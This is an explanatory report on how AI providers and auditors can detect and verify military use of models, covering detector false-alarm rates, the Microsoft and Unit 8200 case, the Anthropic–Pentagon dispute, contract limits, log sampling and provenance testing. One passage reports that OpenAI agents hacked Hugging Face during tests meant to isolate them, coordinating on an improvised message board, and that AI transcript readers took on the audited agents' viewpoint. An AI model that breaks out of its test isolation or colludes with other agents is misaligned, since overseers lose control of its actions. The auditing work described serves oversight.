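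Huo's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that Russian operatives used ChatGPT to write updates for their bosses, which exposed their part in campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) also describes users who had ChatGPT polish work reports about the operation they were running.

The published cases don't rule out that engineers use ChatGPT for weapons, because OpenAI and Anthropic publish only selected cases, and what each company finds depends partly on what it looks for. Anthropic added conventional weapons as a category only after its November 2025 report. Its *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) found that models could do some military and intelligence tasks that once required scarce, highly trained experts.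 OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that some operators use different models for different stages of their work, so each company sees only part of the operation, and that part may look harmless.

### Why most flags are wrong

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when its target is rare. Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 100 belong to covert military users. Its detector catches 90% of those users and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else.

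The detector finds 90 of the 100 military users, but it also flags 1% of the other 999,900 accounts, which is 9,999. Fewer than one in a hundred of the 10,089 flagged accounts therefore belongs to a military user. Reviewing them all at an hour each would take five or six investigators about a year, and the detector would still have missed ten military users.

These numbers are invented, and a count of bans does not give the real ones, because it omits the users the company missed and the innocent customers it investigated. But the result does not depend much on the details. For half the flags to be right, the detector could wrongly flag only about one innocent account in 11,000. A provider can usually get closer to that rate by raising the score at which it flags an account, but it will then miss more military users.

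A second test helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. If the provider put all 10,089 accounts through a second, equally accurate detector, about 81 military users and 100 innocent ones would remain, a manageable number. In practice, though, the tests will often be wrong about the same people. For example, someone who builds drones to inspect power lines may trigger one detector by writing flight software and the other by ordering motors and cameras.

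Military use is especially hard to detect because much of it resembles civilian office work. A classifier can screen for missile guidance, but armies also translate documents, plan deliveries and summarise news. A classifier that flagged all such tasks would flag a large share of the company's customers.

Outside information improves the accuracy of flags much more than a slightly better classifier does. If a tip narrows the search to 200 accounts, of which 20 are military, the original detector would flag 18 military users and about two innocent ones.

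### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft needed outside information of this kind to learn what one of its military customers was doing. In early 2025, employees and members of the public raised concerns about press reports that the Israeli military was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, in the war in Gaza. Microsoft reviewed the matter internally and hired an outside firm to help establish the facts. The reviewers interviewed dozens of employees and examined documents.

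In May 2025 Microsoft said it had found no evidence that anyone had used Azure or its AI to target or harm people in Gaza, or that the Israeli defence ministry had broken the terms of service. It confirmed it sold the ministry cloud and AI services, including translation. After the attacks of 7 October 2023, it had also given the Israeli government limited emergency help in rescuing hostages, approving some requests and refusing others.

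On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, working with the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call, published a much more specific account of Unit 8200, Israel's military signals intelligence unit. According to the summary of the findings in The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* (2026), the unit had been storing Palestinians' phone calls in a separate, customised area of Azure since 2022. The system took in millions of calls a day, and officers could replay and analyse them over long periods.

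Leaked Microsoft documents referred to 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data on servers in the Netherlands, with a smaller amount in Ireland. It was unclear whether all of it belonged to Unit 8200. Intelligence sources told the Guardian that officers had used the recordings to prepare air strikes. Microsoft said its chief executive, Satya Nadella, had not known what kind of data the unit planned to store.

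Microsoft's standard terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. Nine days after the Guardian's article appeared, the company announced a second review, led by the law firm Covington & Burling with technical help from a consulting firm. It called the new allegations "additional and precise". In September it cut off some of the defence ministry's subscriptions, including certain cloud storage and AI services. Microsoft's president, Smith, explained to employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence for parts of the article, including the ministry's use of Dutch storage and of AI services.

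The Guardian later reported that the recordings appeared to have been moved out of the country after its article came out. Its sources said Unit 8200 planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud. If so, the shutdown ended only Microsoft's part in the surveillance. Many other agreements between Microsoft and the ministry, such as licences for Windows and Office, continued.

The second review ended in June 2026. Its factual findings had not changed since September, according to Ynet's *Microsoft changes its human rights policy following review*. Microsoft promised to make stricter checks before signing contracts with national security agencies, review how it oversees staff with security clearances in some countries outside the United States, revisit its policies when political conditions change, and open an anonymous reporting channel. Arab News' *Microsoft to tighten human rights controls following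 inquiry* (2026) also lists clearer guidance for staff.

When a provider says it did not know about a use of its systems, it may mean only that its head office did not know. Some people inside Microsoft may already have had information that the company needed. The Israeli newspaper Globes reported that Microsoft had investigated whether its Israeli subsidiary was open enough with headquarters about the ministry's use of its systems. The Guardian reported that the inquiry also considered whether Israeli employees felt torn between the company and the military. The subsidiary's head, Alon Haimovich, left in May 2026, and several managers responsible for governance reportedly left too. Microsoft's published summary of the review does not mention the departures.

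### The files that Microsoft did not open

Neither review examined the contents of the ministry's files. The second relied on Microsoft's business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. Smith said the company does not access customers' content in such investigations.

This commitment protects every other customer. Hospitals, banks and foreign ministries keep confidential files on Azure, and few would do so if Microsoft opened them whenever a newspaper made an accusation. Smith acknowledged that this trust has business value. Anthropic's investigators, by contrast, read conversations in detail, according to the company's report. In requests that Moonshot had forwarded, they found internal code and live passwords from Chinese companies that did not know Anthropic was receiving their data.

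Microsoft could establish that the ministry was using a lot of storage in the Netherlands, but the commitment prevented it from confirming that the files were phone calls. It also could not find out whose calls they were, how long the unit kept them or whether they had led to air strikes. Microsoft acted on circumstantial evidence and its customer's terms of service. That was enough to decide whether to keep selling a service, but it would be weak evidence for a public finding about what the unit had done.

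The commitment also protects the wrong people in a case like this one. Smith presented Microsoft's ban on mass surveillance and its respect for customers' data as two parts of the same concern for privacy, but here they conflicted. The customer was the military, and the people whose calls it had allegedly recorded were not customers and had no say in whether anyone could check. An independent reviewer who examined a small sample in confidence might have settled the matter with less intrusion than a general search, but Microsoft's rule did not allow one.

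Some of the Guardian's sources came from Israeli intelligence and could say what the recordings were for, which invoices would not have shown. Smith thanked the newspaper and wrote that its sources outside Microsoft had information the company could not access because of its privacy commitments. Leaked company documents showed how much data there was and where it was stored.

The article also gave Microsoft something specific to look for. The storage bills presumably existed in May 2025, but the first review was asking whether Microsoft's products had harmed anyone, which can't be determined from a bill. Once the Guardian had named a unit, a type of data and a country, the same sort of record became useful as evidence. The new reporting channel may bring in similar leads from Microsoft's own staff, but the intelligence officers who knew what was in the files did not work for Microsoft.

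## Contract limits on military use and the means of checking them

Microsoft's ban on mass surveillance gave it grounds to stop providing some services to the Israeli defence ministry, but did not help it find the surveillance. A contract written specially for a military customer can have the same gap, because the customer can promise not to do something without giving the supplier a way to check.

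### What a limit needs besides its wording

Suppose a company sells speech-recognition software to a navy under a contract that bars the navy from running it on phone calls by its own country's citizens. If the navy breaks that term, whether the company finds out depends on what else the two sides agreed.

The most direct check is access to usage logs. An engineer who read a sample of the transcripts would soon notice domestic calls, which dates and hours of audio alone would not reveal. A navy has good reason to refuse access to the transcripts, since they would reveal its listening posts' targets to the supplier. Company staff with security clearances could read them on the navy's own network, but they might be unable to share their findings with a chief executive who had no clearance.

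Control of deployment means deciding where the software runs. The company could change the software or switch it off on its own servers, but not on a ship.

A technical safeguard could make the software reject calls from domestic numbers, so nobody would have to look for breaches. But it would also reject a distress call from a fishing boat, and an officer might discover this only during the emergency. Finally, the company may have a right to terminate the contract, but this is useful only if the company learns of the breach, and it achieves little if the navy can keep running its copy of the software.

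### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic set strictly worded limits but had almost none of these checks. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon had used Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, through other companies' platforms since March 2025. By January 2026 the usage policy for this work allowed offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision.

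The court described these prohibitions as purely contractual, with no technical means for Anthropic to enforce them. Claude Gov included a monitoring tool that gave each prompt a risk score, but the tool could not block anything. Someone with access to the network could perhaps have used the scores to look for forbidden surveillance, but Anthropic could not see them.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing whether to put Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil portal. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 9 January 2026 the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

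Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons mainly because it thought Claude was not reliable enough for a task in which a mistake could kill people. On surveillance, it also argued that AI makes it possible to watch Americans in ways that existing law was not written to address, so a use could be lawful and still be the kind of mass surveillance the company wanted to prevent. It also feared that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended.

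Hegseth told Anthropic's leaders on 24 February that their concerns were "understandable", but that no supplier would hold a veto over the Pentagon. The Pentagon's position is partly reasonable, because elected governments, not software companies, normally decide how armed forces fight, and an officer planning an operation needs to know that a tool will work. Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a supplier who reserves control over lawful military uses creates operational uncertainty.

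Officials can see a check on military use as a demand for a veto. According to Under Secretary Emil Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to either limit. Anthropic would have learned about at least some borderline uses from these calls, but Michael took the requirement to mean that the company wanted an approval role in military operations. Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the district court's order, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on operational decisions beyond the usage policy itself.

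Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree. He threatened to label it a supply-chain risk if it refused, or to use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On the 27th President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, though departments such as the Pentagon had up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the supply-chain label the same day and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic. In early March the Pentagon made the label formal under two separate statutes, and Anthropic sued in two courts.

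### The conflicting rulings

Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August 2026. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that refusing contract terms did not make Anthropic a supply-chain risk under the statute in her case. The Pentagon was still free to choose another supplier. Lawfare, a national security law publication, similarly noted that the government needs no extraordinary powers to stop using a vendor.

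The technical evidence had also changed during the case. Michael's original memorandum warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during an operation. The company replied that it did not have the access to do this and that a deployed model does not change on its own. Government lawyers did not dispute this, and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version. Lin noted that the Pentagon tests every new model before using it and decides when to install it, and that other technology suppliers could also try to hide something in an update.

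The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Circuit, 2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

Katsas's conclusion did not depend on a kill switch, because Anthropic already influences Claude's behavior through the values and restrictions it trains into the model before delivery. He wrote that these restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. There had also been a recent dispute over whether Anthropic's contractual limits covered an operation abroad. In his view, both problems left the department unsure whether Claude would perform when needed.

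The two judges weighed some of the same history very differently. Lin's order describes a 2025 refusal at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency that was using the ordinary commercial Claude. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Apart from the dispute over usage limits, Anthropic had received only praise from its government customers for the military version. Katsas's point does not depend on past complaints from those customers, because a commander may reasonably worry about a refusal that has not happened yet.

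The courts disagreed partly because they were considering different statutes. Lin was applying a law about the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or "subvert" a national security system, which she read as aimed at covert acts. The 2018 law before the D.C. Circuit refers to "any person" who may "manipulate" a product or its operation. That wording more easily fits an American company that openly trains its model to refuse some requests. But the courts also reached conflicting constitutional conclusions about the same dispute. Katsas held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting an essential contract term, not for its opinions, and had given it a fair opportunity to object.

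His argument about influence is harder to reconcile with the Pentagon's other contracts. The government conceded before Lin that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. OpenAI, whose agreement the Pentagon accepted on 27 February, says it runs its own safeguards on the military's system and can update them. That would give it more influence over a system already in use than Anthropic had. The Pentagon seems to have treated the two companies differently because Anthropic refused to accept the Pentagon's clause, and the majority also took that refusal to be the reason for the exclusion.

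The ruling makes some checks riskier for a company to ask for. The majority's reasoning clearly could be used against built-in refusals. Read-only access to logs should be less risky, because a company that can only read logs cannot stop an operation. But the 2018 law also covers the risk that someone may "extract data" from a system to surveil its use, and a department that disliked an audit clause could try to describe it as that kind of risk.

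Both results stand for now. Michael announced on 3 September that Anthropic was still a designated risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling* (2026). The announcement did not necessarily defy Lin, because the D.C. Circuit had declined in April to suspend the designation it was reviewing. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the supply of AI during a war. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November.

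### What Anthropic knew about Claude in operations

The dispute also produced a little evidence about Claude's use in combat. On 3 January 2026 American forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Martinez (2026), in *AI Technology Played a Key Role in U.S. Capture of Nicolás Maduro*, relays a White House correspondent's account that the September ruling confirmed Claude's involvement. Claude's role in the operation remains undisclosed, and could have been anything from summarising reports to helping choose when to strike.

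In his March memorandum, Michael complained that Anthropic's leadership had questioned the use of its technology during active military operations. He later explained that an unnamed Anthropic executive had made a comment to a company that supplies operational software to the Pentagon. Lin could not tell from the record whether the executive doubted that Claude could do the job, objected on moral or legal grounds, or had some other concern. Michael identified nothing Anthropic had done to stop the use, and the government did not dispute that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had told the department he had no objection.

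Amodei gave that assurance before the president's order of 27 February. The war with Iran began on the 28th, so the exchange cannot have been about the war and was more likely about Venezuela. Anthropic knew something about an operation without being able to see the prompts, so the information must have come from a customer, a contractor, the press or someone else who knew. Relying on such sources is a fragile way to monitor a contract. Anthropic is known to have asked a contractor about an operation only once, and a memorandum explaining why the company was a threat mentioned the question.

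Anthropic knew less about how Claude was used in the Iran war. The Maven targeting system reportedly still ran on Claude when the war started. The Next Web reported in June that Amodei did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in a strike that killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. He said that a human makes the final decision in such cases, which may be true, but he was describing how the system is meant to work. Without the logs, he could not say whether anyone had used Claude for the strike or what output it had given them.

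It is just as hard to establish when the military stopped using Claude. Hegseth's six months would have ended in late August, and a Pentagon memorandum of 5 March gave units 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products. Lin blocked the measures in her case from late March but left the Pentagon free to change suppliers. By Michael's account, the work on Maven had moved to other models months before September. The department was still preparing in September to move the last classified work by October, which is consistent with his account if Maven moved first.

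It is unclear whether the department has cancelled its contracts with Anthropic. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reports that it did so after the designation, but government lawyers argued before Lin that Anthropic had not yet lost its federal contracts. Usage logs could show when the last analyst stopped using Claude, but they are on government networks, so Anthropic cannot check whether the department has stopped. Anthropic also had no way to check whether the department was keeping to the contract limits.

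### OpenAI's agreement of February 2026

OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified systems on the day Anthropic's deadline expired. It published part of the text the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The company named three uses it would not support: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. It argued that it had better protection than Anthropic because it did not rely on a usage policy alone.

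OpenAI's models run only in the cloud, not on drones or other equipment in the field. The company controls its "safety stack", the safeguards around the models, which include classifiers it can run and update. Engineers with security clearances help the government use the system, and cleared safety researchers are "in the loop". The company says this arrangement lets it verify independently that nobody crosses its limits. It could terminate the contract if the government broke the terms.

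The Anthropic court record supports part of OpenAI's argument, since Claude Gov's limits depended on a usage policy that Anthropic could not enforce. But the wording OpenAI published is looser.

| | Anthropic's arrangement | OpenAI's agreement, as published |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | Prohibited lethal autonomous warfare | Prohibits independent direction of weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control |
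| Surveillance of Americans | Prohibited mass surveillance | Prohibits intentional domestic surveillance, "consistent with applicable laws" |
| Usage records | Anthropic could see neither prompts nor risk scores | OpenAI runs classifiers; the published terms give no right to read logs |
| Company staff | Answered the Pentagon's feedback and requests | Cleared engineers and researchers take part |
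| Control after deployment | None | Cloud only, with safeguards that OpenAI controls |

The weapons clause first allows use for "all lawful purposes". It then bars OpenAI's system from directing autonomous weapons where existing rules require human control. The Pentagon directive it cites regulates such weapons and requires testing, but does not ban them. The clause therefore does not forbid OpenAI's system from directing a weapon that the rules allow to act without human control.

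OpenAI argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on board, which its cloud-only agreement rules out. A drone that loses its radio link cannot use a model in a data centre. The cloud-only limit is a real restriction, and it is easier to check than a promise about purposes because OpenAI knows where it has installed its models. It would do less to restrict a weapon that stays connected, or a drone loaded with a list of targets that a model drew up earlier in the cloud.

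The original surveillance clause barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, which left room for constrained monitoring. On 2 March OpenAI added language prohibiting deliberate tracking of Americans, including with personal data bought from commercial brokers. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. These are substantial improvements, but the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" could still lead to disputes over cases such as an analyst gathering Americans' data while looking for foreigners.

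OpenAI also says that its contract refers to the laws and policies as they exist today, so later changes would not loosen the limits. But in the text it published, only the weapons directive is dated. The other references are to named laws or to "applicable" rules, which would ordinarily include later amendments. An unpublished part of the contract may specify which versions apply.

Critics replied that outsiders had no proof that any of the safeguards worked. Amodei called the safety layer "safety theater" in an internal memo later published by The Information. He was writing about a direct competitor hours after losing the Pentagon's business, so his view deserves somewhat less weight. OpenAI also has an interest in describing its own checks favorably.

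The checks could still be considerable. If an officer asked the model to match Americans' phone locations against a list of people who attended a protest, OpenAI's classifier might flag the request, and a cleared researcher might read it and recognise what it was. The contract terms would then give the company grounds to object. This works only if someone keeps the request long enough for the researcher to read it, and the researcher is allowed to see it and report it to someone with authority to end the contract. The published terms cover none of these steps. Secrecy rules would probably keep the finding from the public in any case.

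### "Lawful operational use"

The Pentagon's eight agreements for classified networks, announced on 1 May 2026, use a still simpler standard, "lawful operational use". The announcement listed no prohibited uses and mentioned no right for a company to check how its AI is used, though individual contracts may include both. OpenAI is one of the eight companies, but the announcement did not make clear how its February terms fit with the new agreement.

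This standard has advantages for a military customer. A different set of prohibitions from each of eight suppliers would be confusing, particularly when a contractor can swap one model for another inside the same product. The law also binds the Pentagon whether or not a supplier agrees with it. Congress can change the law and courts can sometimes enforce it, whereas a company's managers decide its usage policy.

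A company has trouble checking a contract limit that only requires use to be "lawful". If a contract prohibits tracking Americans with purchased data, an engineer who sees such data in a prompt can recognise a probable breach. Under a lawfulness standard, the engineer would also have to know who authorised the work, for what purpose and under which legal opinion, and some of those opinions are classified. The customer has this information and is the first to decide whether its own conduct is legal. Anthropic has also worried about gaps in surveillance law, and a use that falls into one of those gaps would not breach a lawfulness standard.

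Outsiders are in an even weaker position. They have the Pentagon's announcement, the passages OpenAI chose to release, and the contract papers The Intercept obtained by suing.

### Google, Amazon and Israel's Nimbus contract

A government can also use a contract to stop its suppliers from imposing limits. In 2021 Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with Israel worth about $1.2 billion. In October 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported on its terms, citing leaked documents from Israel's finance ministry and people familiar with the negotiations.

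According to their report, the contract bars both companies from restricting how Israeli government bodies, including the security services, use their clouds. The companies may not suspend service even if a customer breaks their standard terms. Israeli officials had reportedly feared that employees, shareholders or campaigners would press the companies to withdraw over Israel's treatment of Palestinians.

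If this account is right, Google and Amazon could not cut off a ministry's services as Microsoft did, and could do little even if they found a breach. The reported terms also make Unit 8200's reported plan to move its recordings to Amazon's cloud more significant. Before the leak, Google had said that the ministries using Nimbus agree to follow its terms of service and acceptable use policy, and that the work was not directed at sensitive military or intelligence tasks. The first statement is hard to reconcile with the leaked terms, unless Israel promised to follow rules that Google had no power to enforce.

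The journalists also described a clause for cases in which a foreign court or investigator ordered one of the companies to hand over Israeli data and forbade it to tell Israel. The clause reportedly required the company to signal secretly to Israel that it had handed over data, and to which country.

Google and Amazon denied evading their legal obligations, and Amazon said it had no process for getting around confidentiality duties attached to lawful orders. Israel's finance ministry also denied that it made companies break the law. The report described what the contract required, according to the leaked documents, but did not establish that either company had ever sent a signal. A signal could alert people under investigation that an investigator had confidentially obtained Israeli military data, giving them time to move or delete anything the investigator had not yet reached.

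## What outside auditors can find in records and in the model

Contracts for classified networks seem to give suppliers few ways to check how the military uses their models. An outside auditor with good access could learn more. The auditor can examine records to learn who used a system and for what, and examine the model to learn what it can do and how it has been changed. Neither audit can replace the other. An army can do secret work with an unmodified public model, and an audit of that model would find nothing unusual. Finding that a model was trained on pictures of tanks also doesn't show that the military used it, since it may never have left the laboratory.

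### What each kind of access allows

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) classifies investigations by what the investigator can access. With black-box access, an investigator can only send requests to a model and read the answers. Grey-box access means having the records of a running system, such as its logs and the operator's standing instructions, but not the model's weights or training data. White-box access means having the weights, the training data and the training settings.

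White-box access to a model does not necessarily include the logs of its use. For example, Anthropic trained the models it supplies to the Pentagon, but the Pentagon holds the records of their use. *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that there is still no shared definition of access and that outsiders mostly depend on what companies choose to allow.

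| Access | What the auditor can do | What it could reveal about military use |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Send requests and read the answers | What the model can do, and whether it resembles a known model |
| Usage logs | Read who asked for what | The use itself, if the auditor can recognise it |
| Model internals | Compare weights or internal activity between versions | That someone changed the model, and sometimes in what direction |
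| Training records | Search the material that went into the model | What someone trained it on |

How much auditors gain from deeper access to a model depends on the task. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks as auditors, varying each auditor's size, number of queries and access to the model's internals. Queries and auditor size mattered more than access to internals for measuring whether a model treated two groups differently, but access to internals was decisive for detecting whether a developer had reported the model's real answers. Access to a single layer of internal activity gave most of the benefit for detecting lies by four large language models.

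Goyal and colleagues also cite an auditing game in which four teams looked for a hidden objective in a model. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found it, and the team that could only send queries did not.

The first two experiments used small classifiers, so they are weaker evidence about large models. The artificial auditors also had to learn from labelled examples. Training one to detect military adaptation would require many models known to have been adapted for military use, which armies seldom share.

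### How many records an auditor has to read

Consider again the translation service to which an army intelligence unit uploads tapped phone calls. Suppose it keeps 10,000 transcripts, of which 50 are the unit's. Nobody needs to read them all, because a random sample will probably include at least one of the 50. If N is the number of records, d the number that are military and β the chance of missing all of them that the auditor will accept, the sample size is about

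n ≈ N(1 − β<sup>1/d</sup>)

A random sample of n out of N records misses any particular record with probability 1 − n/N, so it misses all d military records with probability of about (1 − n/N)<sup>d</sup>. To limit that probability to β, an auditor needs to read about N(1 − β<sup>1/d</sup>) records. With N = 10,000, d = 50 and β = 0.05, this is about 582, so an auditor who reads under 6% of the records has a 95% chance of reading at least one military record.

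The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, also chooses its sample sizes based on the chance of including at least one defective item. Krieger and Burr's *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* explains that the agency bases the number of defects in this calculation on how many it would take to acquire a significant quantity of nuclear material. There is no agreed equivalent for AI, and one request about a target may matter more than a thousand requests to translate manuals. If only five of the 10,000 transcripts were military, the auditor would need to read about 4,500 to have the same 95% chance of finding at least one.

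An auditor may read a military record without recognising it, because the tapped calls are about dinner and lifts to work. The rule so far assumes that the auditor always recognises one. Let q be the probability that the auditor recognises a military record after reading it. The chance of both drawing a given military record and recognising it is qn/N, so the auditor has to divide the earlier sample size by q. At q = 0.2, the sample grows from 582 to about 2,910. At q = 0.05, it would have to exceed 10,000, the total number of transcripts, and even reading all of them would detect the use with a probability of only 1 − 0.95<sup>50</sup>, or about 92%.

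This calculation assumes that the auditor's chances of recognising different records are independent, which is optimistic if all the calls look innocent for the same reason. In the extreme case, an auditor who fails to recognise one call fails to recognise them all, and reading all 10,000 gives only a 5% chance of detection. However, an auditor learns more from reading forty questions about steering software together than separately, so it may be better to sample whole accounts than single requests.

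Helping an auditor recognise the unit's calls can therefore matter more than providing more transcripts. An auditor with q = 0.05 who reads 582 transcripts has about a 14% chance of detecting the unit. Giving the auditor every transcript raises the chance to 92%. Explaining how to recognise the unit's calls, for example by naming the account that uploaded them, raises it to 95% with only the original 582. This second approach also exposes far fewer of the other customers' conversations, and such exposure was Microsoft's worry about opening files.

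### An audit of records at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during tests that should have isolated the agents from one another. Three researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, a safety research group, spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their work there and their answers to seven agreed questions. The incident was not military, but the researchers faced many of the difficulties that auditors of military use would face.

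The researchers had 1.2 million entries from a message board that the agents had improvised, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. OpenAI found most of the transcripts by searching for the board's address. Using the board almost always left its address in an agent's transcript, so the search found nearly every agent involved. An auditor has no comparable search term for a military customer's requests unless they already know an account, a name or a project.

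The sampling rule also works only if the records are complete. METR checked this by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the transcripts of the agents that had written them. It estimated that its transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. An auditor at the translation service could similarly pick 100 charges from the billing system and look for the matching transcripts. If the service had deleted them, the auditor would at least know that transcripts were missing.

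The researchers could not question the main model involved or search OpenAI's systems themselves, though the company supplied more data when they asked. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information beyond the scope and terms of the work. METR said OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the conclusions except where its report noted it.

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or pieces of words), so the researchers left most of the reading to AI agents, using about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. They found that these AI readers were often unreliable and repeatedly took on the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading, without questioning it. AI can greatly increase the number of records an auditor reviews. But if it accepts a customer's stated purpose just as readily, the auditor may cover all 10,000 records at a very low q.

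### Whether one model derives from another

Auditors may not be able to see the logs of a model on a classified network, but if they can send it questions, a provenance test may establish whether it derives from a particular civilian model. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) gives the reported military use of Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1, in breach of its licence, as an example of why such tests are useful.

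The test gives the same unfinished snippets of text to the suspect model and its supposed parent, and counts how often both choose the same next token. It then repeats the count between the suspect and several control models that cannot be its ancestors. If the suspect matches the supposed parent significantly more often than it matches any of the controls, at the usual 5% level, the test classifies it as a descendant.

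Nikolić and colleagues tried this test on more than 600 models with 3,000 prompts each. Between 90% and 95% of the relationships it reported were real, and it found 80–90% of those that existed. Using more prompts turned up more true descendants but also more false ones, because unrelated models trained on similar text tend to give similar answers. The share of reported relationships that were real fell below 10% when the test used only four control models, chosen at random from the more varied of two collections. Controls for a military model could be difficult to find, since they should share its specialism but not its ancestry.

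The 2025 test did much worse on another set of models. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) compared 770 pairs of models, 98 of them related. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unrelated pairs, the 2025 test found only 19.4% of the related ones, while Stemma's method found 87.8%. Much of the gap came from comparing a model that continues raw text with one that expects a chat. When both models received raw text, the best older method found 81.6% and Stemma's found 89.8%.

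Stemma uses 40 multiple-choice questions. The tester chooses questions on which the parent model consistently and confidently gives an answer that differs from the official one and that an unrelated model seldom picks. A suspect model that makes the same unusual choices is probably related to the parent. The method takes its name from the study of old manuscripts, in which scholars similarly trace copies through inherited variants.

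At these error rates, if a ministry ran 200 models and ten of them derived from a particular civilian model, Stemma would find about nine of the ten and wrongly flag about two others. Zhang and colleagues advise against basing an accusation on a score alone.

Tests on a model's weights are more reliable than tests on its answers, according to *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), because the weights are stable while the answers vary. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) reports very strong statistical evidence that the models were related for all 69 related pairs among 21 models with the same design. One of these models had been trained on another 750 billion tokens after it was derived from its parent, far more than an army would normally need to adapt a model.

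*Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) separated descendants from other models perfectly on its benchmarks. It counted distilled models, which learn by imitating another model's answers, as unrelated because they inherit behaviour but not weights. Stemma's benchmark counts them as relatives. An auditor checking whether an army used a civilian model would have to decide whether copying its behaviour counts as use.

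A developer that has kept its training records has another way to test whether a suspect model was derived from its own. Examples used late in training affect a model more strongly than those used early. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) therefore proposes checking whether the suspect model's behaviour correlates with the order of the examples in the developer's training run. An independently trained model should show no such correlation, and one that the paper tested showed almost none. The test does not require the suspect model's weights.

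Someone who conceals a model's origin or purpose can make all these tests less reliable, and most of the published error rates come from trials in which no one was trying to hide these facts.

A provenance test could still settle some factual disputes. An inspector allowed to ask the Maven targeting system 40 questions might be able to establish from the answers whose model was inside it, and to repeat the test after the contractor changed suppliers. A positive result would connect a civilian model to a military product, but would not reveal what operators had asked the model to do.

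### Comparing a public version with a government one

When a company makes a separate government version of a model, an auditor with access to both versions can send them the same prompts and compare the responses. The number of refusals is an obvious measure, since military customers have asked for few refusals and Anthropic announced that its national security models refuse less.

Suppose the public version refuses 20% of a set of prompts and the government version refuses 10%. An auditor would need roughly 200 prompts per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, meaning a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. If the rates were 2% and 1%, the auditor would need about 2,300 prompts per version. These figures treat the two sets of answers as independent. Comparing the answers prompt by prompt usually takes fewer prompts,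 because both versions tend to refuse the same questions.

The choice of prompts largely determines which of these cases the auditor faces. DeepSeek R1 refused 1.3% of the questions in *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a test about military law and rules of engagement. It refused 25.8% of the 221 prompts that US Army veterans wrote for *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026). The veterans wanted realistic requests that a model was likely to refuse. This was the lowest refusal rate among the 31 public models tested, and the highest was 98.2%.

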